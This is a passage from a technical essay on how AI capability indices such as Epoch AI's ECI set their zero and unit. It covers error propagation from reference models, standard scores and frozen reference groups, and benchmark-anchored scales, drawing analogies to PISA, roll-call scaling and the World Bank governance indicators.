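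Reference models also make the unit easier to picture, as Ho and colleagues do with GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps. Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 174, is 2.2 times as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is. But Ho and colleagues warn that intuitions about AI models are often vague. They ask what tasks a system two GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps beyond today's best could do, which we can't tell just from being familiar with GPT-4 and GPT-5.

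### When a reference model's estimate is wrong

The formula for E contains three estimated capabilities, so it contains three possible errors. Write t for the model's position, (C − C_A)/(C_B − C_A), so that E = 130 + 20t. Let dC, dC_A and dC_B be small changes in the three raw capabilities. The numerator of t then changes by dC − dC_A and the denominator by dC_B − dC_A. By the usual rule for the change in a fraction, t changes by

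[(dC − dC_A) − t(dC_B − dC_A)] / (C_B − C_A).

Collecting the terms in dC_A and multiplying by 20 gives the change in the published score:

dE = 20/(C_B − C_A) × [dC − (1 − t)dC_A − t·dC_B].

The model's own error always has a weight of 1, while the weights of the reference models' errors depend on where the model falls on the scale. For a model halfway between the two reference models, each of their errors has a weight of one half. For a model beyond GPT-5, t is greater than 1, so GPT-5's error counts more than the model's own.

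Suppose a refit raises GPT-5's raw capability from 2.65 to 2.69 and changes nothing else. The gap between the reference models grows from 0.84 to 0.88, and a raw unit shrinks from 23.8 to 22.7 points. Every model's distance from 130 therefore shrinks by about 4.5%:

- GPT-4 rises from 125.0 to 125.2.
- o3-high falls from 146.7 to 145.9.
- A model at 170 falls to 168.2.
- A model at 174 falls to 172.0.

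GPT-5 itself stays at 150. Someone who reads only the published scores would think the newest models had become worse, although the only new information is that GPT-5 is slightly better than the earlier fit implied.

An error in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's raw capability can move other models' scores in opposite directions. If the estimate rises from 1.81 to 1.85, the gap shrinks to 0.80 and each raw unit becomes 25 points. GPT-4 falls to 123.8, but the model at 170 rises to 171.0 because the increase in points per raw unit more than offsets its smaller raw lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

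The next table gives the weights at several places on the scale. The last column gives the combined error from the two reference models as a multiple of the typical error in either one, assuming their errors are independent and have the same typical size.

| Published score | t | Weight of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error | Weight of GPT-5's error | Combined size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2.2 |
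| 125 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 140 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 150 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.0 |
| 160 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.6 |
| 174 | 2.2 | 1.2 | −2.2 | 2.5 |

The combined effect is smallest at 140 and grows above and below that score. If each reference model has a typical error of 0.04 raw units, or about one ECI point, the reference models alone contribute an error of about 0.7 points at 140 and 2.4 at 174. When Epoch AI launched the index, GPT-5 was close to the top of the scale, so nearly all the models people wanted to compare scored between the two reference models or below them. The highest score is now 24 points above GPT-5, more than the distance between the two reference models.

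In practice the errors are not independent, since one misleading benchmark can raise the estimates of all the models tested on it. These shared errors cancel only partly. If GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are both estimated 0.04 too high, the errors in the bracket sum to 0.04 − 2.2 × 0.04 = −0.048, and Fable's published score is 1.1 points too low.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Epoch AI publishes an interval for every model except the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Its Bayesian fit produces thousands of draws, each a complete set of plausible capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Epoch AI converts each draw separately so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The missing intervals result from this conversion and don't imply that Epoch AI knows the two models' capabilities exactly. Epoch AI notes that every other interval describes a position relative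 to these two models.

Three invented draws make the effect visible. The new model has the same raw capability in each of them.

| Draw | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raw | GPT-5, raw | New model, raw | New model, published scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 2.65 | 3.49 | 170.0 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 2.69 | 3.49 | 168.2 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 2.65 | 3.49 | 171.0 |

Converting from the raw scale to the published scale moves all the variation from the reference models' scores to the new model's score.

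The 2026 edition, which predates the Bayesian fit but also leaves the two reference models without intervals, has a pattern that fits this explanation. Three versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-72B all have scores of about 129, very close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their intervals are lopsided in the same way: the upper ends are 1.6 to 1.9 points above the scores, and the lower ends 4.3 to 6.2 points below. Five separate errors would be unlikely to look so similar. A shared error in Claude 3.5 Sonnet would produce this pattern, because all five models fall together whenever its estimate rises. (Similar benchmark coverage could also contribute.)

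Interval width also changes along the scale. The interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, at 149.6, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. Some of this difference must come from how many benchmarks each model was tested on and how informative they were, so it does not isolate the effect of distance along the scale.

The reference models would have intervals if Epoch AI applied one fixed conversion, say 86.9 + 23.8C, to all the draws. Those intervals would be relative to the ECI's raw scale, which sets the average benchmark difficulty to 0 and the geometric mean of the slopes to 1, so an interval for GPT-5 would describe its position relative to the average benchmark. Benchmark scores don't determine the zero or the unit, so an interval always depends on what the publisher holds fixed. Epoch AI's choice to fix the reference models' scores is reasonable for an index whose users mostly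 compare AI models with one another, provided they don't take the missing intervals to mean that those models' capabilities are known perfectly.

### Comparing two models

The intervals of two models are a poor guide to the difference between them. Claude Fable 5.2 is at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169. In the earlier example, where GPT-5's raw capability rose by 0.04, these scores would fall to 172.0 and 167.2. Each changes by about two points, but the lead only shrinks from 5.0 to 4.8. The difference between two published scores is

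20 × (C₁ − C₂) / (C_B − C_A),

so an error in the reference models can stretch or shrink the lead but cannot reverse it. If the two intervals overlap because of errors that both models share, the overlap says little about which model is better.

Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap before ranking one above the other is too strict, even without shared errors. Suppose two models have independent errors and 95% intervals of ±6 points. Their intervals overlap whenever the models are less than 12 points apart. But independent errors partly cancel, so the 95% interval for the difference is only ±8.5 points, and a 10-point lead is statistically significant even though the intervals overlap. This matters for leaderboards that treat overlap as a tie. Arena publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could have given all the models' intervals. When it began giving more weight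 to rarely seen models in July 2025, Arena expected wider intervals and therefore more ties.

The direct remedy is to publish intervals for differences, but 200 models form 19,900 pairs, too many for a table. Firth and de Menezes proposed a compact substitute in *Quasi-variances* (2004). They give each item one number, chosen so that the sum of any two numbers is as close as possible to the variance of the difference between those two items. Readers can then estimate the uncertainty of any comparison, whichever item served as the reference.

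Suppose three models, P, Q and R, have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05 raw units, and P is the reference model. A publisher would report standard errors of 0 for P, 0.050 for Q and 0.064 for R. A reader who combined the last two in the usual way would get √(0.050² + 0.064²), or 0.081, for the difference between Q and R. The correct value is √(0.03² + 0.05²), or 0.058. The reader's figure is too large because it counts P's error twice, although that error cancels in the comparison. The quasi-variances here are 0.0016 for P, 0.0009 for Q and 0.0025 for R, and adding any two of them gives the correct variance for the difference between those models.

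Quasi-variances work well on scales with a fixed unit, such as Chatbot Arena's or the ECI's raw scale. They work less well on the published ECI scale, where the difference between the two reference models is exactly 20 in every draw. The variance of that difference is 0, so the two models' quasi-variances must add up to 0. The error that comes from the unit also grows with the distance between two models, which one number per model cannot represent in general. Publishing the draws themselves would be a more complete solution for the ECI. Anyone could then calculate the interval for any difference, or count the share of draws in which one model beats another. That share would not depend on the reference models, because the conversion never changes the order of the models within a draw.

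Another approach is to choose the constraint that gives the smallest errors. In *Asymptotic Comparison of Identifying Constraints for Bradley-Terry Models*, Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) proved that, among linear constraints, requiring the scores to add up to zero minimises the sum of the variances of the estimated scores, and they recommend it for that reason. For example, if n models have independent errors with variance s², measuring them from one reference model gives the other n − 1 models a variance of 2s² each, or 2(n − 1)s² in total. Measuring them from their average gives a total of (n − 1)s², half as much.

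This shortens the published intervals but adds no information about which model is better, because the variance of the difference between two models is 2s² under both constraints. Dropping the single reference model makes the error bars less misleading when readers compare them by eye, but the zero then depends on which models are in the list.

### Legislators as reference points

Political scientists use the same method to place legislators on a scale from left to right. In *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (2004), Clinton, Jackman and Rivers estimate each legislator's position, or ideal point, from recorded votes. The probability of a vote in favour depends on βx − α, where x is the legislator's position and α and β belong to the bill. They use the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic, but this also leaves the zero and unit free. In one dimension, fixing the positions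 of two legislators determines both, for example by placing a well-known liberal at −1 and a well-known conservative at +1. In d dimensions, d + 1 legislators are enough if their positions do not all lie in a space of lower dimension (three legislators in a plane must not be on one line).

The fixed legislators' positions have no uncertainty, like the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and everyone else's position is relative to theirs. But political scientists can choose legislators near the two ends of the chamber. Most others then have a t between 0 and 1, where the two weights add up to 1 and neither reference error is magnified. A publisher of AI scores can do this only for models that already exist. New models keep scoring above the upper reference model, so any fixed pair gradually becomes a worse choice for the top of the scale, which attracts the most interest.

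### Choosing good reference models

By the error formula, the unit is more precise when the reference models are farther apart. If each model's score has a typical error of 0.04 raw units, the gap between the two scores has a typical error of 0.057. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-high are 0.84 apart, so this is a 7% error in the unit. For o3-high and GPT-5-high, which are only 0.14 apart, it would be 40%. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 2.0 would widen the gap to 1.25 and cut the error to 4.5%.

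But older models often have fewer informative scores. If Claude 2.0's typical error were 0.08 instead of 0.04, the error in the unit would return to about 7%, cancelling the benefit of the wider gap. This is a realistic concern because the 2026 interval for Claude 2.0 is more than 10 points wide, compared with 6.5 for GPT-4o. A good reference model therefore needs many benchmark scores in the range where the benchmark still separates models.

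New benchmarks tend to be too hard for an old reference model. In Epoch AI's early edition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 1% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 87% and 25%. Scores as low as Claude's carry little information about a model's capability, so as the index adds harder benchmarks, GPT-5's estimate will continue to become more precise, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's will depend mostly on old benchmarks. Developers also retire models. Arena points out that it can't collect more votes for a model after that, and nobody can run new benchmarks on it either unless its weights are public.

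Finally, a reference model's name must refer to one fixed system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has two versions, and Epoch AI uses the one from June 2024. The October 2024 version scored 133.6 in the early edition. If Epoch AI had set that version at 130 instead, only 16.4 old points would separate the two reference models, and each old point would become about 1.22 new ones. GPT-4 would fall from 125.7 to 120.4, and a model at 170 would rise to 174.4. Chatbot Arena had the same ambiguity with GPT-4, and by December 2023 LMSYS was rating the model's March and June versions separately.

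### Which GPT-5?

The upper reference model has changed in this way, although the wording of the rule has not. It used to be GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and is now a composite of several settings. The early edition listed GPT-5 separately for each reasoning setting, with 150.00 for medium and 149.63 for high. The ECI now gives each model one score, based on its best result on each benchmark across all settings, so Epoch AI's 2026 edition lists a single GPT-5 at 150.00.

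Switching from medium to high alone would have made little difference. The high setting was 0.37 points lower in the early edition, so placing it at 150 would stretch all distances from 130 by 1.9% and move a model at 170 to 170.8. A composite should usually come out higher than either setting, because it takes the better result wherever there is a choice. For example, the high setting scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, both better than medium. If the composite were one point above the medium setting on the old scale, all distances from 130 would be multiplied by 20/21. A model at 170 would fall to 168.1, and GPT-4 would rise from 125.7 to 125.9.

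That calculation leaves the other models unchanged, but Epoch AI merged their settings too. In the early edition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it, and a composite of the two could gain more than GPT-5's did. Such a model would rise relative to GPT-5 on the new scale, while a model with only one setting would fall. Besides changing the zero and the unit, the redefinition therefore alters the capabilities that enter the fit, by different amounts for different models, so no affine transformation can convert the old scores exactly into the new ones.

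## Fixing the scale with the sample mean and variance

A publisher can avoid relying on one or two reference models by measuring every AI model against the average of all models in the table. IQ tests do this with people, and item response software usually applies a similar rule by default. The zero and unit then hardly depend on any single model. But the average changes whenever the list of models changes, and adding new models tends to raise it because they are usually stronger than old ones.

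### Standard scores

The standard score, or z-score, of an AI model is

z = (C − M) / S,

where M is the mean of the capabilities in the table and S is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. A model of average capability gets 0, and a model one standard deviation above the average gets 1. Publishers who want to avoid negative numbers and decimals rescale z. IQ tests report 100 + 15z, and other tests use 500 + 100z. In the earlier notation, the 100/15 version has k = 15/S and a = 100 − 15M/S.

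Standard scores don't depend on the raw scale. If every capability C becomes a + kC, with k positive, then M becomes a + kM and S becomes kS, so a cancels in the numerator and k cancels in the fraction. Two teams whose raw scales put the same model at 2 and at 120 would publish the same standard score if they averaged over the same list of models. Only the direction of the scale remains undetermined, and requiring positive benchmark slopes fixes it, as before.

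### Stronger newcomers lower the old scores

Suppose a publisher starts with the first five models of the running example, from Claude 2.0 to o1-high. Their mean is 1.772 and their standard deviation is 0.292. Adding o3-high and GPT-5-high when they come out raises the mean to 2.003 and the standard deviation to 0.442. The table shows the 100/15 scores before and after the addition. Its last column uses all 17 models with estimates in Ho and colleagues' list of notable models.

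| AI model | Raw capability C | Five-model list | Seven-model list | All 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 80.9 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 91.2 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 99.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 101.9 | 93.5 | 88.9 |
| o1-high | 2.28 | 126.1 | 109.4 | 108.4 |
| o3-high | 2.51 | – | 117.2 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-high | 2.65 | – | 121.9 | 123.8 |

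No raw estimate differs between the columns. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet goes from slightly above average to well below it when the two new models arrive, and its lead over GPT-4 shrinks from 10.8 points to 7.1. The higher mean pushes all the old scores down, and the larger standard deviation squeezes them together. The two effects combine into one affine transformation,

new score = 26.1 + 0.661 × old score.

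The strongest old models' scores fall the most. Claude 2.0 drops by 1.4 points and o1-high by almost 17, so the publisher would seem to have revised its assessment of the previous generation's best model in particular. Comparisons within one column are still valid. In both of the last two columns, o1-high is 65% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5-high, as it is on the raw scale.

A real index has many more models, so adding one changes the scores less. Adding a model with standard score z to a list of n models raises the mean by z/(n + 1) standard deviations. With the 179 models in Ho and colleagues' full dataset, a new model two standard deviations above the mean would lower a typical model's score by less than 0.2 points. But new models keep arriving, and if 40 were added at that level, a model that used to score 100 would score 95.4.

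Educational testers can often assume that this year's students resemble last year's, but the same assumption fails badly for AI models. The best models gain about 0.55 raw units a year, which is 1.2 standard deviations of the seven-model list. The drift is also consistently in one direction, so it accumulates from edition to edition, whereas random errors would partly cancel.

The publisher also decides which AI models belong in the list. The last column of the table adds ten models, including the small GPT-4o-mini and several reasoning models, which lowers GPT-4's score by another six points. Either list is defensible. Someone who follows the leading models might leave out the small ones, while someone who studies what people can run on their own computers might include hundreds of them. Scores also depend on whether different settings of the same model count separately. If the seven-model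 list had a separate entry for each of three GPT-5 reasoning settings, all at 2.65, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 89.3 instead of 93.5.

### Assuming a standard normal distribution

A publisher standardises estimated scores after the fit, whereas item response software usually sets the scale during the fit. It does this by assuming that abilities come from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Merkle and colleagues explain that this choice makes numerical integration more efficient. The software needs to integrate because it typically estimates the question parameters by averaging over all the abilities a test taker might have.

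Assuming that abilities follow a bell curve also helps with perfect scores. On a logistic curve, raising the ability estimate for a test taker who got everything right always improves the fit, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. An AI model that gets 100% on every benchmark it takes would pose the same problem. The bell curve makes very high abilities implausible and so keeps the estimate finite. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, uses an assumed distribution partly for this reason, as Okubo explains in *Theoretical Considerations on Scaling Methodology in PISA* (2023).

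*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) calls item response theory "the bedrock for contemporary AI evaluations". The general equation it gives for the theory, σ(aθ − b), works with any zero and unit for the ability θ, so the assumed distribution of ability often has to set both. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit. It applies a family of factor models to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The factors have normal distributions with mean 0, and the general factor, which influences results on all benchmarks, has a variance of 1. One unit of general capability is therefore one standard deviation among the leaderboard's entries.

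The mean of 0 and the variance of 1 are conventions, so no benchmark data could show them to be wrong. But the software also assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and that each AI model is an independent draw from one population. These assumptions can be false, and Hardy and colleagues point out that the second is false for their leaderboard. Many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, and two of their three methods try to correct for this. Such copies also shift the scale. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, adding 500 variants of a model one standard deviation below average to a list of 4,000 models would raise a previously average model's score from 100 to 101.7.

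An assumed distribution pulls each estimate towards the mean, more strongly when the evidence is weak. In the simplest case, with normal errors, the software divides the unadjusted standard score by 1 + s², where s is the standard error of that score. A new AI model three standard deviations above the average would score 145 without the adjustment. With many benchmark results and s = 0.2, it scores 143.3. With few results and s = 0.6, it scores only 133.1. As more results reduced s from 0.6 to 0.2, its published score would rise by about ten points without any change in the model.

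The two versions of the rule therefore affect the scores differently. Standardising after the fit multiplies all distances between models by the same factor, so anyone can undo it. But the pull towards the mean differs between models, so no affine transformation can remove it. Because of this pull, the estimated scores also don't have a standard deviation of 1, even though the assumed distribution does. If every model had s² = 0.2, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.91.

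The pull is a particular problem for the newest models. A single bell curve for all years makes a record-breaking model an unlikely outlier, although models normally set a new record every few months. A statistician could let the centre of the curve rise with release date, but the scores would then partly reflect an assumption about the trend they are meant to measure. Ho and colleagues avoid this circularity by leaving release dates out of their fit.

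### A trend that standardising hid

If a publisher standardises each year's results separately, the average is zero every year, whatever the results, because the average of z is (M − M)/S. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators had this property until 2025. They rate more than 200 economies on six aspects of government, including the rule of law and the control of corruption, in a series that starts in 1996.

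*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the old method and the revision that replaced it in December 2025. The indicators combine 35 surveys and expert assessments. Like the linear factor model, the old method gave each source an intercept and a loading, but it re-estimated both every year. It also assumed that governance had a standard normal distribution across countries each year.

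If government improved equally in all countries between two years, the average rating in every source would go up. Because the model kept the average governance score at 0, the rise would appear as higher intercepts for the sources, as if the experts had become more generous, and every country would keep its old score. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that the old rule made global trends "mechanically unobservable".

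In the revised model, each source keeps the same intercept and loading in all years, so a general rise in the ratings now has to show up as better governance. The world average can move from year to year, but its average from 1996 to 2024 has to be 0. When the World Bank recalculated the series back to 1996, regulatory quality and government effectiveness both rose significantly. For regulatory quality, all the confidence intervals from 2005 onwards were above that of 1996. Rule of law and control of corruption had no clear trend.

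The old rule had done limited damage because the world average had moved little. Jiang and colleagues say that comparisons over time depended on such changes being small, and that the evidence supports this for governance. In a capability index, however, the average is the fastest-moving feature of the data, and restandardising every year would hide its movement from readers.

The revision still sets the variance to 1 in every year. Under the old model this was only a choice of unit, because each year's loadings could rescale to compensate. Now that the loadings are constant, the ratings contain information about whether countries are becoming more or less alike, and fixing the variance discards some of it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is an additional restriction on a more general model. An AI index that did the same would assume that the spread among models stays constant,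 which is doubtful when developers release very small and very large models at the same time.

The World Bank also added a scale from 0 to 100 that doesn't use an average. An imaginary country with the worst possible rating from every globally representative source scores 0, and one with the best possible ratings scores 100. This works because the statistical model is linear. In a logistic model such as the ECI's, an AI model with 100% on every benchmark would have infinite capability, so a perfect score can't define the top of the scale.

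### Why averaging is still attractive

The sample mean and standard deviation have a real advantage over reference models, which is that errors in many estimates largely cancel. If the raw estimate of model i changes by a small amount dCᵢ, the mean changes by dCᵢ/n and the standard deviation by zᵢdCᵢ/n. The standard score of another model j therefore changes by

−(1 + zᵢzⱼ) × dCᵢ / (nS).

If two models in a list of 179 are each two standard deviations above the average, an error in one model's estimate shifts the other's score by 5/179 of that error, or less than 3%. On the ECI scale, by contrast, an error in GPT-5's estimate shifts the score of a model at 174 points by 220% of that error.

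If all the errors are independent and have the same typical size, the errors in the zero and unit together add an error of √((1 + z²)/n) times that size to a model's score, where z is the model's distance from the mean in standard deviations and n is the number of models. For a model three standard deviations above the average of 179 models, the factor is 0.24. If reference models fix the scale instead, the factor is 2.5 for a model at 174 ECI points. Errors that many models share don't average out, but they are a problem with reference models too.

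For a comparison at one date, the drift doesn't matter either. A standard score then shows where a model stands in the current field. If capabilities follow a bell curve, a model with z = 1 is better than about 84% of the others. A company choosing among today's models, or a researcher checking whether open models lag behind closed ones this month, loses nothing by using such scores. The publisher also doesn't have to worry that a reference model will be retired or renamed.

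Standardising estimates afterwards can also give results close to those of the more elaborate method. As a check, Jiang and colleagues averaged the governance sources with equal weights and standardised the results over all years together. For 2024, the correlation with their main estimates was at least 0.97 in all six dimensions. But each country has several sources, and the agreement would probably be weaker for AI models with only a few benchmark scores.

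### Freezing a reference group

The obvious fix is for the publisher to choose a reference group once and compute M and S from that group alone in every later edition. If the group is the five models up to o1-high, adding o3-high and GPT-5-high changes none of the old scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays at 101.9, while o3-high gets 137.9 and GPT-5-high gets 145.0.

The publisher has to freeze the group's membership, not just the numbers 1.772 and 0.292. Those numbers belong to the raw scale of one fit, and a refit may use a different raw scale. Recomputing M and S from the same five models after each refit corrects for any difference in scale.

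PISA similarly set its reading scale in its first cycle, in 2000, so that students in OECD countries had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Later cycles use repeated questions to report scores on that same scale, so the OECD average can change. NDTV's *Are Teenagers Becoming Weaker Readers In Digital Age?* reports that the average reading score fell from 489 in 2015 to 461 in 2025. The drop of 28 points is 0.28 of the standard deviation among students in 2000. The OECD equates it to roughly one and a half years of learning, according to The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows in the world’s wealthiest countries*. If PISA had reset the OECD mean to 500 in each cycle, the average would have been 500 in both years.

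The frozen group also protects PISA from changes in who takes part. Okubo notes that newly participating countries tend to have more low-performing students than OECD members. If PISA standardised over all participants, these newcomers would lower the mean and every other country would seem to improve. The AI example has the same fault, but its newcomers are stronger, so the old scores fall.

Freezing the group removes the drift from new members, but M and S still depend on estimates that change when new data arrive. If a refit raises o1-high from 2.28 to 2.32 and leaves the other models unchanged, the mean of the five-model group rises to 1.780, its standard deviation rises to 0.306, and GPT-5-high falls from 145.0 to 142.6. A larger group would reduce such changes. With n members, the error from the zero and the unit is again √((1 + z²)/n) times the typical error of one member, where z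 is now the distance from the group's mean in group standard deviations.

The ECI's two-model rule is the smallest case of this method. Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 is the same as setting their mean to 140 and their standard deviation to 10. A model at 174 then has z = 3.4, and the formula gives √(12.56/2), or 2.5, the same factor found for two reference models. A group of 50 models with the same mean and standard deviation would reduce the factor to 0.5.

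Even a large group becomes less useful as AI models improve. In a group of 50 with a standard deviation of 0.44 raw units, if the best available model is two standard deviations above the group's mean, the error from the scale is 0.32 times the typical error in a member's own estimate. If the best available model's capability rises by 0.55 raw units a year, it would be about seven standard deviations above the mean after four years, and the two errors would be equal. By then, most of the group would also be too weak for the new benchmarks, like any old reference model.

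## Fixing the scale with benchmarks and parameter constraints

A publisher can fix the scale with benchmarks instead of AI models. One benchmark is enough, because its difficulty can set the zero and its slope can set the unit. Ho and colleagues did this with WinoGrande. The ECI's current fit instead uses averages over all its benchmarks, and Epoch AI then converts the results to the published scale.

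### WinoGrande as the anchor

Ho and colleagues hold WinoGrande's slope at 1 during the fit. Afterwards they shift all capabilities and difficulties so that WinoGrande's difficulty is 0. Suppose another team fits the same statistical model in other units and gets a difficulty D_W and a slope α_W for WinoGrande. A model with capability C in those units then has the published score

α_W(C − D_W).

For example, GPT-5-high scored 126.5 on the earlier scale, which had a = 100 and k = 10. WinoGrande has a difficulty of 100 and a slope of 0.1 on that scale, so GPT-5-high's score converts to 0.1 × (126.5 − 100) = 2.65, the score that Ho and colleagues report.

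The formula is also the expression inside WinoGrande's response curve, so each score is the logarithm of a model's predicted odds of success on WinoGrande. GPT-4's score of 1.60 corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 83%, and GPT-5-high's 2.65 to 93%. This interpretation is weak for the best models because their capabilities are estimated mainly from harder benchmarks. For example, the fitted curve predicts 91% for o1-high, but Ho and colleagues expect it would get nearly everything right. If it scored 98%, the logarithm of its odds would be 3.9, far above its published score of 2.28.

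The zero also depends on how researchers treat lucky guesses. WinoGrande has two answer options, so guessing gives 50%. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the ECI fit rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0%, so a rescaled 50% corresponds to 75% of questions answered correctly. Without this step, a model that only guessed would get a capability score equal to WinoGrande's difficulty.

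### An error in one slope

If the estimate of α_W is 5% too high and everything else is correct, every published score is 5% too far from zero. GPT-4 goes from 1.60 to 1.68 and GPT-5-high from 2.65 to 2.78. The yearly gain of the best models goes from 0.55 to 0.58 units. Relative distances within the edition stay the same. An error in D_W would shift all scores by the same amount.

Scores from new AI models do little to correct the slope. Making WinoGrande's curve 5% steeper raises the expected score of a model at 1.60 by 1.1 percentage points and that of GPT-5-high by 0.8 points. For a model at 4.4, the level that Ho and colleagues project for October 2028, the increase is only 0.2 points, from 98.8% to 99.0%. These increases are small compared with the typical gap between predicted and observed scores, which is about ten points across the whole dataset.

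Many new models will have no WinoGrande score. Epoch AI takes its WinoGrande results from developers' reports, and developers have little reason to report scores on a test that their models saturate.

Ho and colleagues' two fits show how much such an anchor can move. The main fit uses data from 2023 onwards, and the second adds about 100 older scores.

| AI model | Main fit | With older data |
|---|---|---|
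| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| o1-high | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| o3-high | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| GPT-5-high | 2.65 | 2.61 |

The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5-high shrinks by about 6%, from 1.05 to 0.99. But the formula 0.11 + 0.943 × old score reproduces the whole last column to two decimals, so the relative spacing of these five models hardly changed. The older data mostly changed WinoGrande's estimated curve relative to the models, which changed the zero and the unit.

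The choice of anchor benchmark matters more when researchers compare two fits. Ho and colleagues asked whether AI models seem more capable on benchmarks whose results developers publicise than on others. They fitted the two groups separately, with one benchmark included in both to give the fits a common scale, and tried many benchmarks as this anchor. On average, models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicised group. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the benchmarks were divided at random, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor. No anchor gave a statistically significant result, but a less even-handed researcher could have reported only the most favourable one.

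### The average benchmark in the ECI

The current ECI fit reduces the dependence on any one benchmark. Epoch AI requires the benchmark difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to 1. The average difficulty is then 0, and the geometric mean of the slopes (the nth root of the product of n slopes) is 1. If another fit has average difficulty M_D and geometric mean slope G, its capabilities convert to

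G(C − M_D).

This is the WinoGrande formula with an average benchmark in place of WinoGrande. A 5% error in the slope of one of 38 benchmarks now changes the unit by only 0.13%.

The geometric mean also limits the influence of an unusually steep benchmark. If 58 benchmarks have a slope of 1 and another has a slope of 10, the arithmetic mean is 1.15, but the geometric mean is 1.04.

These averages change whenever Epoch AI adds a benchmark. If 38 benchmarks have an average difficulty of 0 and a new one has a difficulty of 3, the average of all 39 is 3/39, or about 0.08. Bringing it back to 0 lowers every capability and difficulty by 0.08. New benchmarks tend to be hard, so the shifts accumulate. Adding 21 such benchmarks, which would bring the total to the 59 in the current fit, would lower every raw capability by 63/59, or 1.07 units. The unit can also change. If the slopes of the first 38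 benchmarks have a geometric mean of 1 and the 39th has a slope of 2, all distances on the raw scale grow by 1.8%.

None of this affects the published scores, because the conversion to 130 and 150 uses only a model's position between the two reference models. Take Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, o1-high at 2.28 and GPT-5-high at 2.65. Lowering all three by 3/39 gives 1.733, 2.203 and 2.573. The position of o1-high is 0.47/0.84 before and after, so its score is still 141.2. A stretch of 1.8% multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally and cancels as well. (The new benchmark's actual results can still change the models' relative positions, which is a separate effect.)

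Epoch AI therefore needs the raw constraints mainly for computation. Its priors for capability and difficulty are flat between −50 and 50. Without a constraint on the zero, the sampling routine could move all capabilities and difficulties up or down together by dozens of units without changing any prediction. Capability, difficulty and slope are so strongly correlated, even with both constraints, that the default routine needs about 12,000 draws in each of its four runs. Epoch AI estimates these correlations in a short pilot run, after which 1,000 draws per run are normally enough.

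### Penalties depend on the scale

Without a penalty in the fit, every pair of constraints that fixes the zero and the unit gives the same results, expressed in different numbers. Ho and colleagues use a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameter values to the squared prediction errors. Changing the scale changes this penalty but not the errors, so the choice of constraints can affect the results.

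Suppose the penalty counts the squares of all capabilities, difficulties and slopes equally. Let A be the sum of the squared capabilities and difficulties, and B the sum of the squared slopes. Stretching the scale by k changes the penalty from A + B to

k²A + B/k²,

which is smallest when k⁴ = B/A. With A = 160 and B = 10, the best k is 0.5, and the penalty falls from 170 to 80. The penalty also selects a zero, because the sum A is smallest when the capabilities and difficulties together average 0. A penalised fit therefore has a zero and a unit even if nobody imposes a constraint. Only the direction remains open, since changing the sign of every parameter leaves all the squares the same.

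Imposing a constraint during the fit moves the scale away from the one the penalty would select, which can change how AI models compare. Suppose the scores of models P and Q imply the same capability c, but P has many more scores. Let the squared errors grow as w(C − c)² as the estimate C moves away from c, with w = 10 for P and w = 1 for Q. With a penalty of 0.1 × C², the best estimate is wc/(w + 0.1). The table shows the results for three choices of the zero.

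| Benchmark at zero | c for both models | Estimate for P | Estimate for Q | P's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.5 | 2.48 | 2.27 | 0.20 |
| 2 units harder | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 3 units harder | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

The evidence is the same in all three rows, yet P's lead shrinks and then reverses. The penalty, like an assumed bell curve, pulls more strongly on Q because Q has fewer scores.

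Ho and colleagues avoid this problem for the zero by shifting the scale only after the fit. But they fix WinoGrande's slope during the fit, which affects the strength of the penalty. If they had instead given a slope of 1 to a benchmark twice as steep as WinoGrande, all capabilities and difficulties would double, and the penalty on their squares would quadruple.

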